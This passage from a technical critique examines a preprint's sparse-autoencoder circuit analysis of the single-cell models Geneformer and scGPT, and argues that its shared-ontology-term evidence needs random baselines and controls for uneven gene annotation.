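The low reproduction rate is a more serious problem for circuits. If retraining replaces more than 95% of the features, an edge between two particular features may exist only in one dictionary. A cosine of 0.9 is a strict threshold, and two features could fall short of it yet respond to the same process. But there is no obvious reason to expect Kendiukhov's Geneformer SAEs to be more stable. They were trained for about 1,200 steps (five passes over a million gene positions, in batches of 4,096), compared with 2,000 for Zhang and colleagues' scGPT dictionaries.

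Two of Kendiukhov's circuit runs partly test how much the dictionary matters, because they use the same Geneformer model and the same 200 K562 cells but different dictionaries. With the K562 dictionary, the most connected features related to Golgi organisation and RNA methylation. With the mixed dictionary, they related to histone modification and RNA processing. The shared-term fraction was 52.9% with the K562 dictionary and 68.8% with the mixed one. It barely changed (68.5%) when the mixed dictionary was kept and the input cells were switched to Tabula Sapiens. Kendiukhov concludes that this kind of coherence is a property of the dictionary, not the cells.

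That result fits poorly with the biological reading, since circuits that describe events in cells might be expected to change when a leukaemia line is replaced by 88 other cell types. Some of the biology persisted when the dictionary changed. In both K562 runs, a layer 0 feature named for DNA repair or damage affects later features for cell division. The comparison is imperfect because the mixed dictionary covers only four layers and the two runs start from different source features.

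### Attention, attribution and probes

The best evidence that Geneformer knows something beyond pairwise co-expression is that its attention matches regulatory pairs in TRRUST. Zhang and colleagues found a simpler source for a similar match in their own networks. They split the average attention between genes $i$ and $j$ into

$$\bar{A}_{ij}=m_i+m_j+R_{ij}$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are each gene's general share of attention and $R_{ij}$ is what remains for that particular pair. In the best attention head, the general shares alone separated 715 TRRUST pairs from other pairs of equally common genes with an AUROC of 0.80. The pair-specific part scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in the median head. TRRUST contains a few hubs with very many partners, so a method can score well just by favouring those genes. Adding up the number of TRRUST pairs that each gene belongs to gave an AUROC of 0.996, although this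 tells us nothing about which partner goes with which.

Attribution methods can fail more severely. Zhang and colleagues trained networks while scrambling the gene identities on every run, so that identity carried no information. Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, still assigned identity 75% to 95% of the credit. Its formula multiplies a gradient by the distance between each vector and a reference point, so a vector far from that point can receive a lot of credit without being informative.

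Their probe experiment separates the information a network's vectors contain from the information the network uses. A linear probe recovered the three cell-level numbers from layer 5 with an $R^2$ of 0.87. But when they swapped the values along the probe's directions between two cells, only 0.23% of the difference in output moved with them, compared with 0.53% for three random directions and 89% for the full state. A feature's name likewise describes information one can read from the vectors, and finding out whether later layers depend on that information requires an intervention.

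Kendiukhov's ablations are interventions, and interventions need controls too. Zhang and colleagues searched for the directions in a network's state that changed the output most when swapped. In untrained networks, swapping these directions had 1.7 times the effect of swapping the entire state. These networks had learned nothing, so the large effect came from the search and the architecture.

Some signals survived the controls. In simulated data with 40 planted transcription factors, Zhang and colleagues deleted one gene at a time and measured how far the cell's vector moved. This distance identified the planted factors with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for gene frequency alone.

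### Random baselines in language models

Researchers have examined SAEs more thoroughly in language models, where similar doubts apply. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions restricted so that they could learn very little. In the best-performing restricted version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so at least 64% (0.8 squared) of its squared length remained random.

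One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. On this measure of interpretability, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. In a test of whether changing features could edit one fact without affecting others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

Training does matter. SAEs with completely fixed random directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE of the same type, and they were also worse at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a case against SAEs themselves.

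They also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. TopK, the type Kendiukhov used, recovered 43%, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. This is encouraging for Kendiukhov's dictionaries, although TopK recovered mostly the common features. If Geneformer has features for particular transcription factors and they are rarely active, a dictionary could miss them, which might also help explain why so few transcription factors passed in the K562 knockdown test.

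Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models after replacing the learned weights with random ones. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features were about as interpretable as those from the trained models. But features from the random models were simpler and tended to respond to only one or a few word fragments, whereas those from the trained models became less tied to particular fragments in later layers.

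Geneformer might not fail the same test. A feature that responds to a single word scores well on interpretability because it is easy to describe, but a feature that responds to a single gene usually matches no pathway, since the enrichment test requires several genes that share a term. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

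### Three checks on the published circuits

Some of the evidence for Kendiukhov's circuits can be compared with what chance would produce, using the published counts. Percentages in this part that Kendiukhov doesn't report come from dividing those counts.

One check makes the chance baseline for Kendiukhov's overlap between ablation and co-activation more exact, by counting only live features (those that activate at least once in a held-out sample):

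| Layers | Features with co-activation links | Live features | Overlap expected by chance | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 4,576 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 4,598 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 4,580 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The largest gap is one percentage point, only slightly more than one standard error given the 1,113 affected features in layer 5. The two analyses also shared no source features, so they never compared the same edge. A useful test would check, for each source feature, whether its co-activation partners are the features that change when it is ablated.

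The method measures only edges from earlier layers to later ones, so Kendiukhov's 300 edges from DNA damage to the cell cycle had to run in that direction. Their lengths are also unremarkable. Edges from DNA repair to the regulation of the mitotic cell cycle span 5.9 layers on average, and those from DNA repair to chromatid segregation span 7.5, while spreading targets evenly over the available layers in the main Geneformer run would give an average of 6.9.

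Kendiukhov also ranks biological processes by their average layer and finds signalling in early layers and gene regulation in late ones, matching their order in a cell. But the choice of source features can produce such a ranking. Only ablated features can be in layer 0, so a process with an average layer below 1, such as the MAPK signalling cascade, must get that average largely from features that Kendiukhov chose to ablate there. An average above 16 must come largely from target features, because Kendiukhov ablated nothing beyond layer 15. There are also 499 pairs of processes with edges in both directions. When an edge runs against the biological order, as from cytokinesis (the final splitting of the cell) to the earlier spindle checkpoint, Kendiukhov calls it feedback, so no edge could count against the claim that layers follow biological time.

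The remaining check is how much of the exhaustive 20-cell map from layer 5 is noise. There are about 55.9 million possible edges between the 4,065 source features and the live features of the three target layers. Kendiukhov found 1,393,850 edges, or 2.5%, which is not far above the roughly 2% that normally distributed noise would produce.

Noise probably produced far fewer edges than that. Many changes are exactly zero, because a later feature that is inactive both before and after the ablation does not change. Zeros count against the sign rule, so the true rate of false edges should be well below 2%. The share of possible edges that pass also falls with depth, from 3.7% in layer 6 to 2.4% in layer 11 and 1.4% in layer 17, which noise alone would not explain.

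Most of the exhaustive map's edges to layer 6 are probably real effects inside Geneformer, and the run with 200 cells also supports this. Noise almost never passes the rule with that many cells, but the 30 layer 5 features in that run still had edges to about 4.2% of the features in layer 6 and 1.4% of those in layer 17. These rates are close to the ones from 20 cells, where noise would have raised them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the 30 features were unusually well annotated.

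Real effects can still be uninformative. The effect of removing a direction could fade gradually as later layers add their output, which would produce the same decline with depth even if no layer used the feature. In the main run, the most frequently affected features are all in layer 16, and each responded to 88 to 93 of the 120 ablated features. Kendiukhov interprets layer 16 as the layer where Geneformer brings different processes together. These features may instead be sensitive to almost any disturbance, much as some genes respond to almost any knockdown.

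### Controls that could answer the objection

Ablating random directions would distinguish between these two explanations. For each source feature, the control would subtract a random direction of the same length at the same gene positions and apply the same edge rule. The random directions should vary in the same way as Geneformer's own vectors, because a direction the model never uses might have an unusually small effect. If the random directions produce about as many edges as real features do, and affect the same targets in layer 16, the edges are weak evidence about the features. If they produce far fewer, the later layers are responding to something specific. The main Geneformer run took 7.5 hours on Apple hardware, so this control would take little compute.

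The enrichment test can also assign names to random directions. Naming each one this way, and then computing the fraction of its edges whose source and target share a term, would show how much of the 52.9% arises without a learned source feature.

Retraining the SAEs would test whether a circuit depends on one training run. Researchers could train, for example, ten SAEs per layer on the same data from different random starts, name their features by the same rule and trace the circuits again. Few individual features may recur, so the circuits should be compared by the processes their features are named after. A link from DNA repair to the kinetochore that appeared in nine of ten runs would be much more credible than one that appeared in two.

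Running the whole procedure on an untrained Geneformer would test all of its steps at once. In language models, Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and in one version they kept the learned vectors for individual words. Keeping Geneformer's learned gene vectors and randomising the rest would show how much of a circuit comes from those vectors alone. Randomising the gene vectors as well would remove everything the model learned. If its circuits still had a shared-term fraction near 53%, the score would reflect the procedure and the databases. A much lower fraction would show that the resemblance to known pathways depends on what Geneformer learned from cells, though sequencing depth could still be part of what it learned.

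## Does a shared ontology term show a biological link?

Kendiukhov's main evidence that the circuits as a whole match known biology is that connected features often share a database term. The shared-term fraction was above one half in all four runs:

| Model | Dictionary | Input cells | Shared-term fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 52.9% |
| Geneformer | Mixed | K562 | 68.8% |
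| Geneformer | Mixed | Tabula Sapiens | 68.5% |
| scGPT | Tabula Sapiens | Tabula Sapiens | 53.0% |

Kendiukhov describes the 52.9% as "far above what would be expected by chance", because the databases contain thousands of terms. But neither the preprint's main text nor its eight supplementary notes estimate what chance would give. Kendiukhov did test another result, the agreement between the two models, against chance by shuffling the labels 1,000 times. Without a similar test for the shared-term fraction, it is hard to tell whether 52.9% is well above chance.

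### How often unrelated features would share a term

Two features are more likely to share a term by chance when each has many terms. If each had only one, drawn at random from 1,500, they would share it about once in 1,500 tries. Kendiukhov chose the source features because they matched many terms. Feature 3717 shares 113 terms with one of its targets, and scGPT's "Protein Catabolism" feature shares 161 with one of its targets, so the two sources have at least 113 and 161 terms. The average annotated feature in Kendiukhov's Geneformer catalogue has about eight (336,067 matches across 43,241 features).

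A list of 20 genes can match more than 100 terms because the databases have many terms for the same biology. For example, GO has separate terms for "cell adhesion" and "cell-cell adhesion", and for "cell migration" and "cell motility" (Ryan, Sahay and colleagues, 2025, *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*). Genes that match one term in such a pair will often match the other. Many matches are also broad. According to the documentation for DRVI, a tool that splits single-cell data into separate factors, enrichment tests usually return high-level processes such as "cell cycle".

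Suppose that a source feature has $a$ terms and a target has $b$, drawn independently from a pool of $N$ equally common terms. The chance that they share at least one is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-a}{b}}{\binom{N}{b}}\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{a}{N}\right)^{b}$$

With 150 terms for the source, 8 for the target and a pool of 1,500, this is about $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. Two unrelated features would then share a term slightly more often than the connected features in the main Geneformer run do. Only the 8 comes from real counts, however, and the result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

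| Terms in the pool | Source has 50 terms | Source has 100 terms | Source has 150 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 24% | 42% | 57% |
| 3,000 | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 15% | 22% |

Kendiukhov doesn't report the size of the pool. The features in the circuits are labelled with 1,126 different GO processes, and the pool also includes their other GO terms and all the terms from the remaining databases. The pool therefore probably has more than 1,500 terms, which would make the lower rows more relevant if all terms were equally common.

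But some terms match far more features than others, so the chance of a shared term depends on how common the source's terms are. With the catalogue's average of 7.8 terms per target, chance would produce the 52.9% rate of shared terms if the source's terms made up about 9% of all matches. For a source with 150 terms, each term would have to match an average of about 11 of the roughly 2,400 annotated features in a layer. Broad terms could easily match that many, but terms for narrow processes might not.

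Two other departures from the formula make coincidences rarer. First, features differ in how many terms they have. If half of the targets had 2 terms and half had 14, the average would still be 8, but the 57% would fall to 48%. Second, a target's eight terms may include several versions of one process, which tend to match the source together or not at all. If the eight terms amount to only three independent chances to match, the figure is 27%. So chance might explain all of the 53% or only a modest part of it, and finding out requires the features' actual term lists.

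The targets may also have more terms than the average feature. Every source feature is annotated, so an edge has terms at both ends whenever its target is annotated. This is true of 59.8% of edges in the main run, whereas 52.4% of all Geneformer features are annotated. The difference could reflect biology or a link between how often a feature is active and how well it matches the databases.

The choice of source features limits what the shared-term fraction can show, even if it turns out to be well above chance. In the exhaustive map of layer 5, Kendiukhov found that 8 of the 20 most connected features had no annotation, and concluded that selecting annotated features gives a misleading picture of the network. The exhaustive study doesn't include a shared-term fraction. Calculating one would show whether the fraction stays as high when source features aren't selected for their annotations,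 although that study also named its features from 50 genes each instead of 20.

### The "universal" 53%

Geneformer and scGPT both score 53%, which Kendiukhov describes as a "universal constant" that holds across architectures and training data. But the two runs differ in the model, the cells used to train the dictionary and the input cells, so the match could be a coincidence. The Geneformer run most similar to the scGPT one uses the mixed dictionary and Tabula Sapiens cells. It scores 68.5%, compared with 53.0% for scGPT, though the dictionaries' training cells still differ.

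Kendiukhov's explanation of the 53% also weakens it as evidence about the models. Kendiukhov attributes it to the hierarchical structure of the databases, which leads about half of all interacting feature pairs to share a term. If that structure largely determines the figure, pairs that don't interact might share a term about as often.

Kendiukhov suggests that the 16-point difference between Geneformer's two dictionaries arises because features trained on diverse cells represent cleaner biological programmes, which then form tighter circuits. This may be right, but a modest difference in the number of terms per feature could have the same effect. In the earlier example, giving the target 11 terms instead of 8 raises the chance of a match from 57% to 69%. Kendiukhov doesn't report how many terms the mixed dictionary's features have.

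The layers differ as well. With the mixed dictionary, all the targets are in layers 5, 11 and 17, while the K562 dictionary has targets in every layer after the first. Kendiukhov compared the number of edges using only the layer pairs that both dictionaries cover, but didn't apply this restriction to the shared-term fraction.

The same difficulty arises when comparing other kinds of models. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) uses SAEs to compare models that process tissue images. A model with more features has "mechanically more chances to match" a known cell type, so the benchmark first clusters every model's features into the same number of groups. The equivalent here would be to compare the dictionaries only on features with similar numbers of terms.

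Changing the input cells barely changed the fraction. In the two mixed-dictionary runs, the number of stated edges fell by 39%, while the fraction moved by only 0.3 percentage points. The same result would be expected even if edges joined annotated features at random, because each feature gets its terms before circuit tracing and keeps them whichever cells go through Geneformer. A new set of cells would then produce different edges but roughly the same fraction.

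This doesn't show that the edges are random, because the fraction could also stay the same if most of the edges in the Tabula Sapiens run appeared in the K562 run. Kendiukhov could distinguish the two cases by reporting how many edges the runs share.

### Shared genes lead to shared terms

Even a fraction well above chance might have a mundane cause. Ablating a feature directly changes only the vectors of genes on which it is active, so the later features it is most likely to affect are those active on the same genes. Those features will match many of the same ontology terms as the ablated one. An edge between them may show only that the model still carries information about those genes several layers later.

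Some of the most prominent circuits connect features with matching labels. In scGPT, a "Proteasome" feature in layer 0 affects other proteasome features in nearly every later layer, and these edges make up 16 of the top 50 circuits. In Geneformer, a "DNA Metabolic Process" feature in layer 5 affects features with the same name in layers 6 and 10, with which it shares 126 and 115 terms, respectively. Kendiukhov calls this circuit "self-reinforcing".

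Each layer has its own dictionary, so the same group of genes can have a new feature at every layer. In Kendiukhov's catalogue, only 2% to 3% of Geneformer's features point in nearly the same direction as a feature in the next layer, but features that point in different directions can still be active on the same genes. Edges between such features may be real effects inside the model. They add to the shared-term fraction, but an edge from one proteasome feature to another is hardly evidence that one process influences another.

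### Why 80% of the edges also count as "novel"

Kendiukhov also used the databases to look for new relationships, labeling features with GO processes and counting two processes as already linked if they shared at least three genes. The four runs together had 37,088 edges with such labels at both ends, and 29,864 of these (80.5%) joined processes with no known link. Kendiukhov calls these candidate novel relationships.

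It may seem odd that more than half of the edges connect related features while four fifths connect processes with no known relation. Both can be true because the first rule searches all of a feature's terms for a match and the second looks only at its label. If the two figures covered the same edges, at least a third of them would count as both related and novel. The gene-level predictions, which Kendiukhov made by pairing the top genes of connected features, give even lower figures:

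| What counts as related | What it applies to | Share that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| The two features share any term | Annotated edges, main Geneformer run | 52.9% |
| The two GO labels have at least three genes in common | GO-labelled edges, all four runs | 19.5% |
| The two genes share at least two GO processes | 975,369 predicted gene pairs | 1.14% |
| STRING or TRRUST lists the two genes as a pair | 975,369 predicted gene pairs | 0.15% |

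None of these rows has a published baseline. For the last two rows, Kendiukhov cautions that pairs derived from co-expression rarely appear in curated databases, so a pair's absence from them is not evidence that it is a new discovery. The same applies to the edges.

The 19.5% is nearly nine times the rate expected from random pairing. The 1,126 processes can be paired in about 633,000 ways, and the reference list has only 14,021 links, so at most 2.2% of randomly chosen pairs would have a known link. This is some evidence that the edges tend to connect related processes. But much of the excess could come from a few highly connected features with broad labels, or from edges between features that have the same genes. The comparison needs a null model that keeps each label's number of edges the same.

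The examples of novel pairs also seem to break the three-gene rule. Kendiukhov highlights these three, which appear in all four runs:

- NADH dehydrogenase assembly (building part of the cell's energy machinery) and protein transport, with 20 shared genes
- aerobic electron transport and mitochondrial translation, with 22
- Golgi organisation and the response to stress in the endoplasmic reticulum (ER), with 43

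Under the stated rule, all three should count as known.

The two gene counts may come from different lists. The rule refers to genes in the databases, whereas the 20 to 43 may be genes found among the top genes of features with each label. They would have to be pooled from several features, since one feature has only 20 top genes. The genes that Kendiukhov names for the Golgi pair fit this explanation, because they include HSPA5 and PDIA6, which help fold proteins in the ER and are not typical Golgi genes. Checking the study's public code should settle the question. If this explanation is right, the features joined by these "novel" links respond to many of the same genes, and the links may have no other basis.

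At least two of the three relationships are also familiar to biologists. Human mitochondria make only 13 proteins, all of them part of the machinery for electron transport and energy production, so the link between electron transport and mitochondrial translation is textbook knowledge. The Golgi receives newly made proteins from the ER, and researchers routinely cause ER stress with brefeldin A, which blocks this traffic. Geneformer and scGPT may well have learned these relationships from the data, but their absence from the reference list shows how incomplete the list is.

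### What a better score would look like

One can defend the shared-term fraction as a screen for edges worth a closer look. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the score depends on how complete and accurate the databases are. The score also misses some biological links because it requires the identical term. Ryan and colleagues cite a comparison of three databases' gene lists for Wnt signalling, a pathway important in development. KEGG lists 148 genes, Reactome 312 and WikiPathways 135, but only 73 are common to all three. If one feature matched KEGG's version of the pathway and another matched Reactome's, the two would not share a term.

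A shared term is a useful screen only if unrelated pairs usually fail it. Suppose one edge in ten joins processes that influence each other, and 90% of these edges share a term. If half of the other edges also share one, passing the screen raises the probability of a real link from 10% to only about 17%. A stricter test that only 30% of real links and 1% of the others pass would raise the probability to 77%. The stricter test misses most of the real links, but it leaves a list that a laboratory could reasonably work through.

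The simplest baseline is the set of pairs that did not become edges, and it may require no new experiments. In the main Geneformer run, Kendiukhov measured the effect of 120 source features on every feature in the later layers, about five million pairs, and only a few per cent became edges. The remaining pairs have the same source features and dictionaries. If 50% of the annotated ones also share a term, the 52.9% for edges means very little, but if only 10% do, Kendiukhov's claim about chance is correct.

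**Permutation among equally annotated features.** A more careful test would replace each edge's target with a random feature from the same layer that is active about as often and has about as many terms, since features with many terms share them more easily. Repeating this 1,000 times would give a range for the fraction of edges whose two features share a term, to compare with the real fraction. The uncertainty should also be based on variation between the 120 source features, not between the 31,176 annotated edges, because all the edges from one source depend on the same list of terms.

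Research on gene function shows how much difference such a baseline can make. In *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture*, Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues (2012) compared the GO terms of 395,328 pairs of related genes from 13 genomes. They asked whether orthologs (the same ancestral gene in different species) or paralogs (copies that arose when a gene was duplicated) have more similar functions. An earlier study had found that paralogs do. But random pairs of genes from one species tend to have more similar terms than random pairs from two species, partly because the number of terms per gene varies between species. This makes paralogs look more similar, because they often come from a single species. After correcting for this and other biases, Altenhoff and colleagues found that orthologs were more similar.

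**Weighting terms by rarity.** Semantic similarity measures give more credit for sharing a rare term than a common one. Most start from a term's information content:

$$\mathrm{IC}(t)=-\log_2 p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of genes that have the term or any narrower term under it. If a term covers 1,000 of 20,000 genes, its information content is 4.3 bits. If it covers 20, the figure is 10 bits. One common formula for the similarity of terms $s$ and $t$ is

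$$\mathrm{sim}(s,t)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{IC}(c)}{\mathrm{IC}(s)+\mathrm{IC}(t)}$$

where $c$ is the most informative term that includes both. The result is 1 for identical terms and close to 0 for terms that have only something like "cellular process" in common. Near-synonyms also get credit. For example, GO places "cell migration" under "cell motility". If the two covered 800 and 1,000 genes, their similarity would be 0.96, although the shared-term fraction treats them as different terms.

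*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* already uses information content to judge single features, because a feature can count as annotated just by matching a generic term. Kendiukhov also weighted terms by rarity when mapping Geneformer's features, so applying the idea to edges would be a small step. Ryan and colleagues list several tools that compute semantic similarity for GO. KEGG and Reactome would need another measure, such as the overlap between gene lists.

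Weighted scores still need a baseline. A source with 150 terms and a target with 8 form 1,200 pairs of terms, and the best of 1,200 scores will often be high by chance. Altenhoff and colleagues used an information-based measure and still had to adjust it for the similarity of random pairs. They also kept only annotations with experimental support, which make up less than 1% of the total. Most of the others were copied between genes with similar sequences, which makes those genes look more alike in function than the experiments show.

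**Limits on term size.** A cruder option is to ignore terms that cover more than, say, 300 genes, which would stop "cell cycle" from connecting half of a leukaemia cell's features. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so it would be best to report the fraction at several cut-offs. If the fraction fell from 53% to 5% as the limit tightened, most of the original matches came from broad terms.

**Removing shared genes.** Two features can match the same terms because they are active on the same genes, and none of these steps deals with that. For each edge, one could delete the genes that appear in both top-20 lists, repeat the enrichment tests on the remaining genes and check whether the features still share a term. If two features both matched proteasome terms because of the same four genes, the match would disappear. If each feature had its own four proteasome genes, with none in common, the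 match would remain, which would suggest that the model connects separate members of the same process. Shorter lists make the enrichment tests weaker, so the permuted pairs should lose the same number of genes.

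## Does uneven annotation of genes distort the result?

A baseline for shared terms would account for chance matches, but the terms come from databases that cover some genes far better than others. Ryan and colleagues used gene sets from October 2024 to count the GO terms for each human gene. TGFB1, which encodes a signalling protein with roles in growth, immunity and cancer, had more than 1,000. C6orf62 had two, and 611 protein-coding genes had none.

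TGFB1 also appears in the circuits, as the first of the top genes listed for feature 2829 in Geneformer's layer 0. This feature matches terms in all five databases. Kendiukhov labels it "MAPK Cascade" and treats it as a hub that coordinates protein breakdown, vesicle transport and RNA processing. A feature with such a well-studied gene near the top of its list is more likely to match terms, whatever its role in Geneformer.

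### How uneven the databases are

Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$G=\frac{D}{2\bar{x}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average number of annotations per gene, and $D$ is the average difference in that number between two genes picked at random. The coefficient is 0 if every gene has the same number and close to 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. For human genes in GO, it rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. By then, on average, genes had about 11 annotations and two genes picked at random differed by about 10. The calculation leaves out genes with no annotations, so the true inequality is larger. Reactome, the other main source of Kendiukhov's labels, was more even, at 0.33.

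Genes that already have many annotations tend to gain more. Researchers who find hundreds of interesting genes usually run an enrichment test and follow up the genes annotated with a familiar term. This work adds annotations to those genes, while genes without terms drop out of the analysis. When Haynes and colleagues simulated several ways GO might have grown, the real trend was closest to the simulations that increasingly favoured genes with many annotations at the start.

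A feature's labels also depend on when someone runs the test. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) repeated enrichment tests on lists of genes whose expression changes in various diseases, using GO versions from 2004 to 2015. It measured the overlap between each set of significant terms and the set from March 2015 as the number of terms in both sets divided by the number in either. When only the gene annotations varied, the median overlap was 0.1 or less for every version up to 2010.

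For example, biologists have known since 1981 that people infected with influenza produce interferon-gamma, but the term "response to interferon-gamma" became significant for the influenza list of 967 genes only with GO versions from 2012 onwards. The term did not exist before 2008, and until 2011 it covered 15 genes, two of which were in the list. In 2012 it covered 87 genes.

Kendiukhov's lists have only 20 genes, so a single annotation can decide the outcome. In the report's earlier example, 4 of a feature's top 20 genes belong to a 200-gene term, and the p-value is 0.00004. If curators had not yet added one of those four genes to the term, the p-value would be about 0.001. Annotations can also be wrong, and Ryan and colleagues cite error rates of 18% to 49% even for curated ones. Kendiukhov used a GO release from January 2024. Repeating the tests with an older and a newer release would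 show how many features get different names.

The kind of experiment behind an annotation matters too. *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function* (Schnoes, Ream and colleagues, 2013) examined 76,137 articles, covering many species, that GO curators had used as experimental evidence. A quarter of the annotated proteins came from 108 articles that each reported on at least 100 proteins. These large experiments yielded less specific terms than small ones, and they were the only source of experimental annotations for about 35% of the human proteins that had any. More than half of the terms from large experiments describe a protein's location in the cell. Those terms don't affect Kendiukhov's labels, which use only GO's Biological Process branch. But 38% describe processes, and if these are broad, they are the kind of term that unrelated features most easily share.

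### A ranking that predicts almost every function

Uneven annotation can make a method look much better than it is. Biologists often predict a gene's function by "guilt by association": if most of a gene's partners in a network help repair DNA, the gene probably does too. To test such a method, they hide the annotations of some genes known to have a given function and check whether the method ranks those genes above others. In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) measured how well a single ranking of genes performs on this test when it is used unchanged for every function.

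The best such ranking puts genes with many terms first. Its exact score for gene $g$ is

$$m(g)=\sum_{i:\,g\in G_i}\frac{1}{N^{\text{in}}_i\,N^{\text{out}}_i}$$

where the sum runs over the terms that include the gene, $N^{\text{in}}_i$ is the number of genes in term $i$ and $N^{\text{out}}_i$ is the number outside it. Without the weights, $m(g)$ would just count the gene's terms.

In a small example, gene A belongs to terms 1, 2 and 3, B to terms 1 and 2, C only to term 1 and D only to term 3, while E and F belong to none. Ranking the genes from A to F puts every member of term 1 above every non-member, so the AUROC for that term is 1, as it is for term 2. For term 3, A is above all four non-members and D is above two of them, which gives 6 correct pairs out of 8, or 0.75. The average AUROC is 0.92, although the ranking contains no information about what any term means.

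On real GO terms, the average AUROC was 0.90. Gillis and Pavlidis stress that this is not a usable prediction method, because they built the ranking from the same annotations it predicts. The danger is that other properties of genes follow the ranking. In their networks, genes with more terms tended to have more connections, so they tried ranking genes by the number of connections alone. The table compares this with GeneMANIA, a prediction program that uses the whole network:

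| Network | Terms predicted | AUROC, whole network | AUROC, number of connections alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | GO | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Protein interactions | KEGG | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Co-expression | GO | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Co-expression | KEGG | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Since 0.5 is chance, the number of connections alone accounts for between 44% and 65% of the above-chance performance, depending on the row.

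Gillis and Pavlidis then built networks with no information about which genes interact with each other. They multiplied the connection counts of the two genes in each pair and joined the pairs with the highest products. GeneMANIA predicted KEGG pathways almost as well with the version based on protein interactions as with the real network.

One suggested control is to compare the predictions with those from random networks in which each gene keeps its own number of connections. This can change which of two results looks stronger. Predictions for oxygen binding had an AUROC of only 0.67, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 random networks would be expected to do as well (p < 0.001). Predictions for interactions between species scored 0.78, but about 3.5% of random networks matched that. A high score was also weak evidence in the CRISPRi test of Geneformer's attention, because a ranking by variance that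 ignored which gene had been turned down scored 0.881.

A correct prediction about a well-studied gene is poor evidence that the method has found a specific relationship. This is true whether the gene has a long list of terms because it takes part in many processes, as some genes do, or because researchers have studied it more than other genes. The prediction can still be correct in either case, so uneven annotation weakens the evidence for the method without making its predictions false.

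### From well-studied genes to well-labelled features

The bias could enter Kendiukhov's circuits through the top-20 lists. Geneformer's input includes only the genes detected in each cell, so genes expressed in most cells supply most of the positions the SAE trains on. These genes are also easier to study in the laboratory and probably have more annotation terms on average. Kendiukhov ranks genes by mean activation, which may work against the bias, since a few unusual positions can put a rarely detected gene in the top 20.

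Suppose all 200 genes of a term are among the 5,000 best-annotated genes, and a feature's top 20 genes are a random draw from those 5,000. The expected number of matches is then 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a random draw from all genes, and the chance of four or more matches is about 0.007 instead of 0.00004. The enrichment test still gives 0.00004, because it assumes all genes are equally likely to have terms. For a term that covers only ten genes, two matches in the top 20 are enough for a p-value of about 0.00004. Tomczak and colleagues found that well-studied genes have more terms and more specific ones, so two such genes could give a feature several narrow labels at once.

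Kendiukhov chooses the source features with the most and strongest matches, which would increase any distortion from uneven annotation. If well-studied genes produce more terms, this rule favours features that contain those genes, and Kendiukhov then scores the circuits by whether their features share terms.

None of Kendiukhov's three studies of features and circuits tests whether uneven annotation distorts the result. Gillis and Pavlidis suspected that it affected enrichment tests, but mention only a preliminary analysis. A simple, direct test would replace every top gene of each source feature with one that has a similar expression level and a similar number of annotation terms, then repeat the enrichment tests. If the real lists match far more terms than the replacements do, the labels reflect how Geneformer groups genes and not just how well biologists have studied them. Many features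 would probably pass, because a random draw of genes, even well-annotated ones, would hardly ever produce a list like MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, the top genes of the layer 0 feature for dividing cells.

Kendiukhov's finding about disease needs the same control. Processes associated with disease have a median of 14 edges in the circuits, compared with 3 for other processes, and Kendiukhov concludes that disease biology occupies central positions. But the disease categories are so broad that they include 1,073 of the 1,126 processes, leaving only 53 for comparison. A process with many annotated genes is more likely both to overlap with a disease category and to label many features, which gives it more edges. Gillis and Pavlidis found that their GO-based ranking predicted the genes behind 4,069 diseases with an average AUROC of 0.76, without using any information about the diseases.

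### The choice of background genes

An enrichment test compares a feature's genes with a background, the set of genes that could have been among them. *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) gives three reasons why the whole genome is usually the wrong background: each technology covers some kinds of genes better than others, it detects some genes more reliably than others, and each tissue expresses a different set of genes. For example, almost any list of genes expressed in the liver will seem enriched for liver functions if the background is the whole genome.

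Suppose, more realistically than in the earlier example, that only 180 of the term's 200 genes are among the 8,000 that the cells express:

| Background | Genes in the term | Expected matches in a list of 20 | Chance of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 genes | 200 | 0.20 | 0.00004 |
| 8,000 expressed genes | 180 | 0.45 | 0.0009 |

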